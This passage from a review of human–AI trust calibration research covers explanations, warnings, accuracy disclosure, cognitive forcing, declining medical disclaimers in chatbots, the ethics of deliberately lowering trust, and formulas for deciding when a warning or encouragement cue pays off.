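The drone experiments used only bare cues. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested reasoned cues in both directions. For each of 30 questions, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, made a final choice and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Laypeople answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for written cases. On their own, laypeople were right 67% of the time and doctors 74%. One version of the AI had accurate confidence scores and was right 71% of the time. Another, used only by laypeople, was overconfident and right 64% of the time. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

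Reliance followed trust closely. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a group that gave no trust ratings. Its rates of over-reliance and under-reliance were about the same, which suggests that rating trust after every question had little effect on behaviour.

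When a participant's trust was 4 or lower, the AI's next answer came with a supporting explanation of three or four sentences. GPT-4o had written these explanations in advance, under instructions to argue convincingly for an option even if it was wrong. At low trust, the explanations cut under-reliance by 13 to 31% across the three settings and improved final accuracy by 10 to 19%. Most of these improvements were significant.

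When trust was 9 or 10, the AI kept its answer but gave a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For example, it diagnosed acute laryngitis but added that the location of the pain might suggest tonsillitis. At high trust, these explanations cut over-reliance by 10 to 23% and improved final accuracy by 8 to 20%. All of these improvements were significant.

The gain in accuracy suggests that counter-explanations did more than make people reluctant to accept advice. The average layperson was slightly less accurate than the AI with good confidence scores. If their errors were independent, the AI was right in about 55% of their disagreements, so a warning that made people reject more of its advice indiscriminately would have slightly reduced the number of right answers. The counter-explanations probably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, perhaps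 because objections to right answers tend to be weaker. Seeing only weak objections may even give people a reason to keep the AI's answer.

Srinivasan and Thomason then gave people in another group supporting explanations when their trust was low and reasons for doubt when it was high. This combination had the highest accuracy and the fewest reliance errors in both tasks where they tried it. The gains at low and high trust were similar to those from each kind of explanation alone, so supporting explanations at one point did not seem to weaken the effect of doubts at another.

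The researchers also replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. The model answered each question ten times with its reasoning, and the program gave the most common answer as advice. It used reasoning for that answer as a supporting explanation and reasoning for the other answer as a counter-explanation. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Final accuracy at low or high trust rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. These figures come from 30 people per group and have no published significance tests.

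Counter-explanations had a built-in advantage in this last test. They were available only when at least one of the model's ten attempts had reached the other answer. Attempts that give different answers probably mean the model is more likely to be wrong, so counter-explanations would tend to appear when people needed them. Supporting explanations were always available, yet they did at least as well.

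All of these results depend on comparing moments when trust was low or high, and the cues could change how often those moments occurred. If supporting explanations quickly restored most people's trust, the people who still had low trust would differ from those with low trust in the group without explanations, even if the two groups were alike at the start. Srinivasan and Thomason used a test that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, but it doesn't correct for this difference.

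The figures also come from few people. In a check that first calculated each person's error rates, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough usable answers at low or high trust. The trends were similar, but one or two unusual participants could strongly affect them.

### Telling people how accurate an AI is

An accuracy figure can also raise or lower reliance, depending on what people expected. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 545 people. They read five transcripts from the 1950s American game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and decided whether to switch.

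The AI's guesses came from GPT-4. The researchers chose transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five, making it a poor, medium or good advisor. About half of the participants learned its accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Effect of AI on accuracy, hidden | Effect of AI on accuracy, disclosed |
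|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

Disclosing the advisors' accuracy significantly lowered reliance on the poor and medium advisors and prevented the loss people suffered from following the poor one. Telling people that the good advisor was right 60% of the time did not significantly change how often they switched or their final accuracy.

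Participants already expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, which may explain why the cue seemed to work only downwards. The figure in the cue was lower than they expected for the poor and medium advisors and about what they expected for the good one. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that the AI was never better than participants expected on average, so they could not test whether learning that an AI is better than expected raises reliance.

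People still relied on the good advisor too little. They were right about 37% of the time on those transcripts before seeing its guesses and 46 to 48% of the time afterwards, but would have been right 60% of the time if they had always followed it. They estimated the AI's accuracy correctly but were about 60% confident in their own guesses, which was much too high. They may have relied on the AI too little because it seemed no better than they were.

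Disclosure therefore addressed a mistake that these participants had not made. It might have been more useful to tell them that people identify the right contestant only about a third of the time. There is some reason to doubt this, since people in Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment who had seen their own errors were no less confident in themselves. However, those people had to judge their performance from separate predictions, and a plain figure for their success rate might be harder to ignore.

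The accuracy figure reduced over-trust in the poor advisor because the best response was to reject nearly all its advice, so participants did not have to tell its right guesses from its wrong ones.

### Bare and reasoned cues compared

Srinivasan and Thomason tested two cues that gave no reasons on the science questions. When trust was high, people had to wait ten seconds between seeing the AI's answer and making their final choice. When trust was low, they saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the AI's answer appeared. The pause reduced reliance errors and improved accuracy, while the thinking message did neither.

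Together with the explanation results, this suggests that cues that give reasons can both lower over-trust and raise under-trust, while cues without reasons only lower over-trust. This may be because someone who follows the AI out of habit needs only time to notice a problem, while someone who distrusts it needs evidence that it is right.

The drone experiments are the main reason to doubt the rule. Their message gave no reasons, yet people who got it relied more on the drone when the weather improved. We can compare the studies by calculating what share of people's mistakes each cue removed:

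| Study and cue | Mistake | Rate without cue | Rate with cue | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pothole study, bare | Relying too much | 78% | 37% | 53% |
| Second pothole study, bare | Relying too much | 72% | 50% | 31% |
| Second pothole study, bare | Relying too little | 32% | 22% | 31% |
| Flying study, bare | Relying too much | 31% | 26% | 16% |
| Flying study, bare | Relying too little | 67% | 51% | 24% |
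| Language model, reasoned | Relying too much | 56.4% | 42.4% | 25% |
| Language model, reasoned | Relying too little | 65.1% | 44.4% | 32% |

The drone figures come from the bad weather in the first pothole study, the second block of the second pothole study, and the first period of good weather and the storm in the flying study. Comparisons between the drone studies and the language model study are rough, because the drone studies measure how often people chose the worse option, while the language model study measures wrong decisions about advice. Comparisons within each study are fairer. In the three studies that tried to move trust in both directions, no cue removed a clearly larger share of over-reliance than of under-reliance. These shares are imprecise because the groups were small, and the second pothole study looks less balanced if we measure the change in percentage points.

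The thinking message may have failed for reasons other than its lack of argument. It appeared before the AI's answer, when participants had nothing new to consider, while the pause came after the answer. It was also about the AI, which these users already distrusted, and gave them no evidence that longer thinking produced better answers. The drone message, by contrast, came right after a choice and questioned it. The thinking message's failure therefore doesn't show that encouragement without an argument would fail in general.

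We also can't tell how much of the improvement from supporting explanations came from their arguments and how much from having to look at the advice for longer. Srinivasan and Thomason made participants wait 15 seconds after the advice appeared before they could answer, so that they would read the explanation. That is longer than the pause that helped people with high trust, and no group with low trust had to wait after seeing advice without an explanation.

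To separate these causes, researchers would have to make everyone wait the same amount of time and vary only whether a reason appears, at both low and high trust. They would also need a bare message that questions the user's choice in both directions, like the one in the drone experiments. They should report changes in the acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. The drone experiments can't show whether a bare message helps people tell right advice from wrong, because people had to choose a method before they saw its result.

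The third view is therefore only partly right, because a cue's timing seems to matter as much as whether it gives reasons. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested showing the same explanations regardless of users' trust. Doctors were less accurate overall when every answer came with a supporting explanation than when none did. Among laypeople using the better-calibrated AI, constant supporting explanations increased under-reliance when trust was low, possibly because people had seen so many convincing arguments for wrong answers that they stopped believing any. Constant counter-explanations helped less than well-timed ones, and with the overconfident AI, highly trusting users did worse with them than with no explanations.

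## Ways of lowering trust on purpose, and their cost in use and satisfaction

Trust dampening is when a system or its designer deliberately lowers trust that is too high. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from Gottman's research on couples, which identified ways to repair trust that was too low and dampen trust that was too high. A robot could dampen trust by warning that it may do badly in the current conditions, asking for help, or showing its teammates an example of how it fails.

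Their theory depends on relationship equity, their term for the goodwill that builds up between two partners. Each positive act adds to it and each negative act subtracts from it. One failure can do little damage when the balance is large, but even a small failure can harm the relationship when the balance is already negative.

They predict that a system will do best if it lowers expectations before a failure. People's trust will then be closer to the right level, and the robot can refer back to its warning when it fails. If it fails without having given a warning, it can only try to repair trust afterwards. A warning that isn't followed by a failure may do some good by making people supervise more closely, but repeated needless warnings could lower people's trust in a trustworthy system.

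This last case could be common. Suppose a system fails on 5 of 100 tasks, and gives a warning before 4 of the failures and 10 of the successes. Most of the failures came with a warning, but 10 of the 14 warnings were unnecessary. de Visser and colleagues offer their predictions as propositions for others to test. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' study, the control group had low confidence scores to warn it of errors, and its bets rose, which fits these predictions.

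When people trust a system too much for a task, Webb and Hunt (2026) suggest in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that a team can lower the trust the task requires instead of lowering people's trust. For example, a search robot could work alone in a simple building and hand control to a person when it has to choose between finishing its search and helping a civilian, so the person doesn't need to trust the robot with that choice.

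### Stating limits at the start

Telling people about a system's limits before they use it should prevent disappointment. According to the expectation confirmation model, a theory from consumer research, satisfaction depends on the gap between what people expected and what they got.

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested this with an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. They set its accuracy at 50% so that it would fall short of the 75% or so that people in a pretest had expected. In their first study, participants tried a short demonstration and then saw one or more of three additions: a dial showing the 50% figure, examples of how the assistant made decisions, and a slider that controlled how readily it highlighted text.

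After the attention checks, 116 people remained. Those who had seen the dial expected the assistant to be right about 68% of the time, and the others expected 79%. The dial showed the correct figure, 50%, but closed only about 40% of the gap between expected and actual accuracy. Perhaps people gave some weight to the demonstration, or didn't believe that anyone would release an assistant that was wrong half the time. People who had seen the dial also felt slightly less in control of the assistant.

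### Warning people while they work

A warning during a task can reach people when they are about to rely on the system. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested such a warning in a Tokyo secondary school in autumn 2025 (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*). Their final sample was 252 pupils aged 12 and 13, who practised solving pairs of linear equations with a tutoring program. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback.

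Pupils saw a message each of the three times the program introduced a new method. One group read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other group saw only an instruction to read his messages carefully. The researchers randomly assigned 12 pupils in each of seven classes to the warning.

Warned pupils asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, and the others 0.75 ($p$ = .02). The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step. The warning therefore seems to have made pupils use the program's help more, whereas we would expect them to use it less if doubt simply made people use the program less.

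Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have wanted more hints to check the earlier ones, or that the warning made them less sure of their own work. They may also have asked for hints without thinking much about them. It is unknown whether they learned more, because class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test. Asking a tutor for a hint also differs from accepting advice, since a pupil can read a hint and reject it.

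### Making people answer first or wait

Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, may lower reliance without giving any information about the AI's quality. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 participants, who had to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. The versions required participants to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

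The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. In 75% of cases, the simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove. The table combines the three forcing versions, which did not differ significantly. Ratings are on a five-point scale.

| Measure | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice on what to remove | 64% | 48% |
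| Followed wrong advice on the whole replacement | 30% | 26% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI in choosing which ingredient to remove, but not in choosing the whole replacement. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI removed the right ingredient 49% of the time. Measured against that baseline, forcing undid less than half of the harm from the AI's bad advice.

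The gain on questions the AI got wrong did not raise overall accuracy, which suggests that people did worse on the questions it got right. Buçinca and colleagues did not report under-reliance, but we can estimate it because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Without forcing, accuracy was 56% overall and 8% when the AI was wrong, so it must have been about 72% when the AI was right. The same calculation gives 67% with forcing. Under-reliance therefore rose from about 28% to 33%, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

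Over-reliance fell by about three times as many points as under-reliance rose, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had responded the same way, forcing would have led them to answer between two and three fewer questions correctly out of every 100.

People who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited most from forcing but liked it least. Among participants in the upper half on this trait, over-reliance when choosing what to remove fell from 77% to 57%, the trust rating fell from 3.89 to 3.56, and the wish to use the system frequently fell from 3.75 to 3.44. In the lower half, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, but neither that drop nor the change in either rating was significant.

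### Arguing against the system's own advice

Srinivasan and Thomason's well-timed counter-explanations gave people reasons to doubt an answer. The results are worse when people see only that someone disagrees.

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's prediction to help them. In the first two experiments, with 428 and 516 participants, some also saw a second opinion on every review. The second opinions lowered over-reliance on the AI but raised under-reliance, and did not significantly change accuracy. In the first experiment, the effects were stronger when the second opinions disagreed with the AI more often. In the second, it made no difference whether the opinions supposedly came from other people or another AI.

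Second opinions often disagreed with the AI when it was right. To address this, a third experiment, with 336 people, let some participants choose when to request a second opinion. Among those who requested at least one, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This may have worked because people asked when they had doubts, which is when disagreement was useful. But these participants chose to ask, and comparing them with similar people in the control group may not remove every difference. Across everyone who had the option, the pattern was much the same as when second opinions always appeared.

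### Making the system seem less human

Designers could also remove features that make a system seem like a person, such as a name, a face or a friendly voice, because these may lead people to assume that it has other human abilities. Webb and Hunt give the example of someone who thinks of a search robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, when it is running a simple control loop.

The evidence here is indirect. *Almost human* (de Visser et al., 2016) found that human-like features made people's trust in an automated agent more resilient. Removing those features might make trust fall faster after an error, which would help if the system is unreliable but lead people to underuse a good one. Removing them might also have little effect on trust in the system's competence, since the apology from Naderi and colleagues' robot affected ratings of communication more than ratings of ability.

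### What lower trust costs

Designers may hesitate to use these methods because they expect users to leave. To judge that risk, we need to consider separately whether people like the system, say they trust it, keep using it, and make good decisions with it. A cue can change one of these without changing the others.

Any loss in liking seems small. In Kocielnik and colleagues' second study, people handled 20 emails with the assistant and then rated its acceptability on a seven-point scale, with questions about whether they would use and recommend it. The average rating was 5.40 among those who had seen one of the three additions and 5.25 among those who had seen none. The difference was not statistically significant, and the published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of about 0.5.

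That result makes a large loss of acceptance unlikely, but of the three additions, only the dial was meant to lower expectations of accuracy. The slider gives people control, which may raise acceptance for other reasons, as it did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments.

The kind of error mattered more. Two versions of the assistant were each right on 10 of 20 emails. The first missed 2 of 7 meeting requests and wrongly highlighted 8 emails that contained none, while the second missed 8 of 13 requests and wrongly highlighted 2 emails. People rated the first version 5.65 for acceptance and the second 5.12, and thought the first was right 71% of the time and the second 58%. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a wrong highlight is easier to recover from than a missed request.

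They report that the additions significantly increased acceptance of the second version, which people liked less. Preparing people for mistakes may help most when the mistakes annoy them. But they got this result by splitting the sample after finding no significant effect overall, so it needs to be replicated.

Cognitive forcing is more concerning, although its average effects on trust and preference were also not significant. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with designs they trusted and preferred less. A company choosing designs by satisfaction ratings might therefore pick the one that encourages more over-reliance. How people feel about their decisions can also differ from how good those decisions are. In a study by Bo and colleagues, participants' confidence often rose more after bad decisions about advice than after good ones.

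People can also use AI without trusting it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a survey about AI and health in which about a third of respondents used AI and trusted it, another third used it without trusting it, and the rest were unsure. A cue could therefore lower trust without changing use, though the survey doesn't show whether the distrustful users would use AI more if they trusted it.

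Companies probably care most about continued use, but these experiments provide the least evidence about it. Participants spent about ten minutes with the email assistant and 15 on the study of meals, while the pupils practiced with the tutoring program for half an hour. None of the experiments could show whether people would still be using the system months later. The claim that lowering trust reduces adoption is therefore an inference from ratings in short studies.

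Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations*, a guide for designers, suggests that telling people a prediction could be wrong may lower their trust in that prediction but lead them to use the product more in the long run, because they are less likely to be disappointed. This agrees with the expectation confirmation model and with de Visser and colleagues' theory of goodwill. A company could test this by randomly giving some new users a cue and comparing how many in each group still use the product after several months.

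Such a trial should also measure decisions, since a cue that drives some people away could still be worthwhile if those who stay decide better. In the study of meals, correct choices of what to remove rose from 42% without AI to 56% when advice was shown immediately, a gain of 14 points. With forcing, the gain was 15 points, so forcing would lose its small advantage if it made people use the AI about 7% less often. For the whole replacement, the gain was 18 points without forcing and 16 with it, so forcing had no benefit to offset a loss of users unless errors caused by wrong advice were more harmful than other errors.

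### The decline of medical disclaimers

AI companies have moved away from one common way of lowering trust, the disclaimer that a model is not a medical professional. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested how often models' answers included this disclaimer. Between February and April 2025, they gave models 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. They submitted each one three times and grouped the results by the year each model was released.

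| Year of model's release | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It gave disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Even this model, the oldest tested, left disclaimers out of about three-quarters of its answers overall, although MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025) calls them a "once-standard practice". Of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

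Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. The other three models from 2025 gave almost none, so the average across all four is about 10%. By that calculation, the rate fell by about half rather than almost to zero.

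Two choices in the method also affect what the figures mean. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer without one could still have been cautious. They also reached the models through developer interfaces, which would not show a permanent notice on a chatbot's website. The study shows that newer models put fewer explicit disclaimers in their answers, but not how many warnings an ordinary user saw each year.

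In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, suggests that companies competing for users may be removing disclaimers to win their trust. He thinks people worry less about false medical advice when there is no disclaimer, and so use the chatbots more.

Companies have a commercial interest in people using AI for health. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both launched health products in January 2026 that let people connect their medical records to a chatbot. But that interest doesn't explain why disclaimers became less common, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine which changes to the models caused the decline. Showing that companies intended the decline to increase use would require evidence of their decisions, such as internal documents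 or testimony.

It is also uncertain whether removing disclaimers increases use, because the study tested models rather than users. In Kıyak and colleagues' trial, the standard notice made little difference to medical students, which suggests that removing a familiar notice may also change little.

A more favourable explanation for some of the decline is that models became more accurate. Among the models tested on images, those with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Under the break-even rule, general warnings are harder to justify for more accurate models. Sharma and colleagues object that even an accurate model can't replace professional advice, and they want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the severity of the case. Such disclaimers could tell people when to be careful, though people might still stop noticing them.

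### Honest information or manipulation

Trust dampening can be defended as honest because it corrects a false belief. People who overestimate a system base their decisions on that belief, and telling them about the system's limits lets them choose better. Every design affects trust, so a designer who knows that users trust a system too much and says nothing is also influencing them.

Deliberately lowering trust is arguably manipulation, because the designer starts with the behaviour they want and then looks for whatever produces it. Kocielnik and colleagues note that earlier research on expectations often used deception, such as showing people only a product's bad reviews or deliberately understating its features. They avoided deception partly because it raises ethical problems and partly because people who keep using a product will discover how good it really is. De Visser and colleagues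 assume that partners who adjust each other's trust are sincere and benevolent, but their theory doesn't guarantee this, and their list of ways to repair trust includes "gas-lighting", or claiming that no error occurred.

One way to settle the dispute is to allow only true cues, which would exclude some designs that researchers have tested. In the study of meals, people who had to wait saw a message that the AI was processing the image, although the researchers had prepared its suggestions in advance. A company that used the same message in a product would be deceiving its users, but it could honestly tell them that the delay gives them time to think.

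The classroom warning is harder to judge. The researchers had written Maddox's hints in advance, without errors, to isolate the effect of the message. One could defend "Maddox can make mistakes" as true of almost any program, but it could still mislead the pupils. They would reasonably have understood that some hints might be wrong, and they changed their behaviour because of a risk that the researchers had tried to remove.

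Even a true cue can leave people with a less accurate picture. In the experiments with city photographs, a true statement about an AI's confidence scores seems to have lowered trust in its answers too. Saying that 20% of recommendations are wrong also gives the same information as saying that 80% are right, so a designer who chooses the first because it makes people more cautious isn't choosing the more truthful statement.

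A cue must therefore be truthful, but it should also leave people with a more accurate belief about the system, which designers can test by asking users how good they think it is. Designers should also be willing to explain the cue. Being willing to explain it matters most when a system monitors a person's trust and responds to it, since people could reasonably object to an AI that chooses its arguments based on their confidence without telling them.

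A different objection applies to cognitive forcing, which restricts people instead of informing them. A hospital might be justified in making doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, because a doctor's mistakes harm patients. Making someone wait 30 seconds for help with a recipe is harder to justify. The benefits may also be unequal, since the significant gains in the study of meals went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking and who did better at the task anyway.

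Warnings can also shift responsibility from companies to users. Pataranutaporn argues that companies free themselves of the obligation to give correct advice when they leave people to judge the answers. He was criticising the removal of disclaimers, but the argument applies to disclaimers too. Telling users to check everything gives them true information, but many can't check a diagnosis, and the company may then blame them for not doing so.

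## Choosing the direction and size of a correction

Before deciding who should see an honest warning or an honest encouragement cue, a designer needs to know whether the system is better than the user at the task, whether the user relies on it too much or too little, and how reliable that diagnosis is. Choosing how strong the cue should be and when to stop showing it makes sense only after that.

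### Which direction pays

A designer can add the costs of the two mistakes to the break-even rule. Let $C_w$ be the cost of accepting wrong advice and $C_r$ the cost of rejecting right advice. As before, $q$ is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_r$ are the falls in acceptance of wrong and right advice. A warning pays only if

$$\Delta_w (1-q)\, C_w > \Delta_r\, q\, C_r.$$

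If $q$ is 0.7 and the warning lowers acceptance of wrong and right advice equally, accepting wrong advice must do more than 2.33 times as much harm as rejecting right advice for the warning to help. For an encouragement cue, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_r$ are rises in acceptance instead of falls, and the cue helps only if the right-hand side is larger.

The value of $q$ depends on the user as well as the system. In a two-option task where the AI is right 90% of the time and users' errors are independent of the AI's, $q$ is about 0.86 for a user who is right 60% of the time alone and about 0.32 for one who is right 95% of the time. If both mistakes are equally harmful and only blunt cues are available, the designer should raise the weaker user's reliance and lower the stronger user's. A designer could measure users' unaided accuracy by asking them to answer a sample of cases before they see the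 advice.

The right direction can also vary between two pieces of advice from the same system. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, had people search simulated buildings for gunmen, with a robot that recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy. Anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time. We can work out what each choice would cost a participant who knew nothing about the building except the robot's advice:

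| Robot's advice | Average time if followed | Average time if rejected | Cost of accepting it wrongly | Cost of rejecting it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds | 4 seconds | 16 seconds |

When the robot recommends light armour, accepting wrong advice does four times as much harm as rejecting right advice. This ratio is above the threshold of 2.33, so a warning helps. For heavy armour the ratio is a quarter, so encouraging people to trust the advice helps, even though the robot is equally accurate in both cases. A general warning about the robot would have improved decisions about light armour but made those about heavy armour worse.

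Akash and colleagues describe participants' readiness to accept the heavy-armour advice as over-trust because the robot was only 70% reliable. By the figures above, however, accepting it was the right choice for anyone without further information. A system's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether people trust it too much.

Designers also have to decide whose losses to count. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company making an assistant for clinicians may worry more about over-reliance, because it could be liable for the results. Patients are also harmed when a doctor rejects the assistant's correct diagnosis, but the company is less likely to be liable for that. If the company sets $C_w$ and $C_r$ by its own legal risk, it will warn doctors more than is good for patients.

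### How sure the diagnosis has to be

A designer may know that a system is better than a user and still not know whether that user relies on it too little. Suppose a cue gains $B$ on average when the diagnosis is right and loses $H$ when it is wrong. If the diagnosis is right with probability $p$, showing the cue gains $pB$ and loses $(1-p)H$, so it pays only if

$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

As an illustration, suppose a warning has $B = 3$ and $H = 2$. It is worth showing only if the diagnosis has more than a 0.40 chance of being right. An encouragement cue that does the same harm when misplaced but helps less, with $B = 1$ and $H = 2$, needs a chance above 0.67. With these numbers, a designer who thinks a diagnosis has an even chance of being right should show the warning but not the encouragement.

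The experiments that pushed trust in both directions found no clear difference in how well the cues worked, so a designer should measure $B$ and $H$ for each cue instead of assuming that warnings are stronger. If encouragement does turn out to be weaker, designers can still use it, but they need better evidence before they do.

The loss $H$ is an average over two kinds of wrong diagnosis. A person who gets a needless warning may have had the right level of trust, or may already have trusted the system too little. If the loss is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, and a third of the wrong diagnoses are of the second kind, $H$ is 2. $H$ rises when a larger share of the wrong diagnoses mistake under-trust for over-trust.

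The designer should show neither cue when the probabilities of over-trust and under-trust are both below their thresholds. Suppose the evidence suggests a 35% chance that a user over-trusts the AI, a 45% chance that they under-trust it and a 20% chance that they do neither. Under-trust is the most likely diagnosis, but neither probability reaches its threshold, so neither cue is worth showing.

### Estimating trust from behaviour

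In most of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, participants rated their trust after every question, and those ratings determined when the program stepped in. They also tested whether a program could estimate the ratings from the interaction alone. They tried four simple formulas, such as the AI's accuracy over its last five answers or a running average that gave recent answers more weight. They also trained a regression model to predict how trust would change after each question. They fitted the methods on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others, which had 900 questions in total.

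The estimates correlated with people's reported trust at between 0.25 and 0.51. Srinivasan and Thomason also measured how well each method found moments of low and high trust, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged moments that are correct with the share of real cases that the method finds. A perfect method scores 1, and no method scored above 0.50 for either low or high trust. The regression model correlated best with reported trust, but it was worse than the running averages at finding moments of high trust (an F1 score of 0.39 against about 0.49).

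If a method with an F1 of 0.50 catches half of the real cases, half of its flags are wrong. That would be good enough for the illustrative warning, which needs 40% of flags to be correct, but not for the encouragement cue, which needs 67%. The designer could make the method strict enough to reach 67%, but at the same F1 it would then catch only 40% of the moments when trust was low.

Even a correct flag shows only that trust is low, which doesn't mean it is too low. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that later research should compare trust with how good the AI is, since high trust may do little harm if the AI is much more accurate than the user. Their formulas also require data on whether each answer was right. Many systems receive that data late or never, for example when a patient goes to another hospital.

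Akash and colleagues estimated trust from whether people followed the robot's recommendation, and mental workload from how long they took to respond. They fitted a model to data from 196 people in which trust and workload could each be low or high. In the fitted model, people with high trust agreed with the robot 98% of the time, and people with low trust disagreed with it more than 99% of the time. Trust in this model is therefore almost the same as agreement, so the model can't be used to distinguish someone who distrusts the robot from someone who saw a good reason to reject one recommendation.

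*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) instead simulated the user. Its model decides by drawing on remembered examples, and its choices about when to rely on an automated assistant in a drone search task matched people's well. Such a simulation could predict how a user will respond to a cue, although matching people's choices doesn't prove that people decide the way the model does.

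Asking users is simpler. Regular ratings barely affected how Srinivasan and Thomason's participants behaved, so a product could probably ask occasionally without distorting the answer.

### Predicting what a cue will change

A designer may not need to estimate trust if a program can predict what the user will do. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) presents Pred-RC, a method that predicts the user's reliance with and without a cue and shows the cue only if it should help.

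They tested it on 60 distorted images of letters and numbers, like those websites use to block bots. For each image, participants chose either to type the characters themselves or to let an AI do it. The AI was right on 90% of images from one source and 60% from another, but on none from two sources it had not seen in training. The researchers mixed the images so that the AI was right on about half overall. The cue was the AI's confidence in its answer, so the same kind of cue could raise or lower reliance.

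For each image, Pred-RC goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the probability $p$ that the AI will read the image correctly.
2. A neural network predicts the probability that the user will choose the AI, once with the cue ($r_1$) and once without it ($r_0$). The network uses the user's history, including earlier images, cues and choices.
3. The program works out how far each prediction is from the AI's chance of success, which gives the gaps $|r_1 - p|$ and $|r_0 - p|$.
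4. It shows the cue if the cue makes the gap smaller by more than a set threshold. A higher threshold means fewer cues.

(The formula in the paper has the inequality in the last step the wrong way round, but the text and the worked example fit this version.)

In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The network predicted that the participant would choose the AI 34.9% of the time without the cue and 65.7% with it. The cue would cut the gap between the AI's chance of success and the participant's predicted chance of choosing it from 50.5 points to 19.7. Pred-RC showed the cue, and the participant chose the AI, which was right.

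Fukuchi and Yamada trained the network on the choices of 151 people who were shown cues at random. At its best, the network predicted 81.6% of choices correctly. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often people chose the AI, because always guessing the more common choice would be right at least half the time.

Another 52 people then did the task with Pred-RC choosing when to show cues. The researchers scored how well these people's choices to use the AI matched the images it could read, and compared the scores with those of the 151 people who had seen random cues. With random cues, people chose less well as the number of cues fell, but with Pred-RC the number made little difference. This difference between the groups was statistically significant ($p$ = .007) but small, and the groups took part at different times, so differences between the people could explain some of it.

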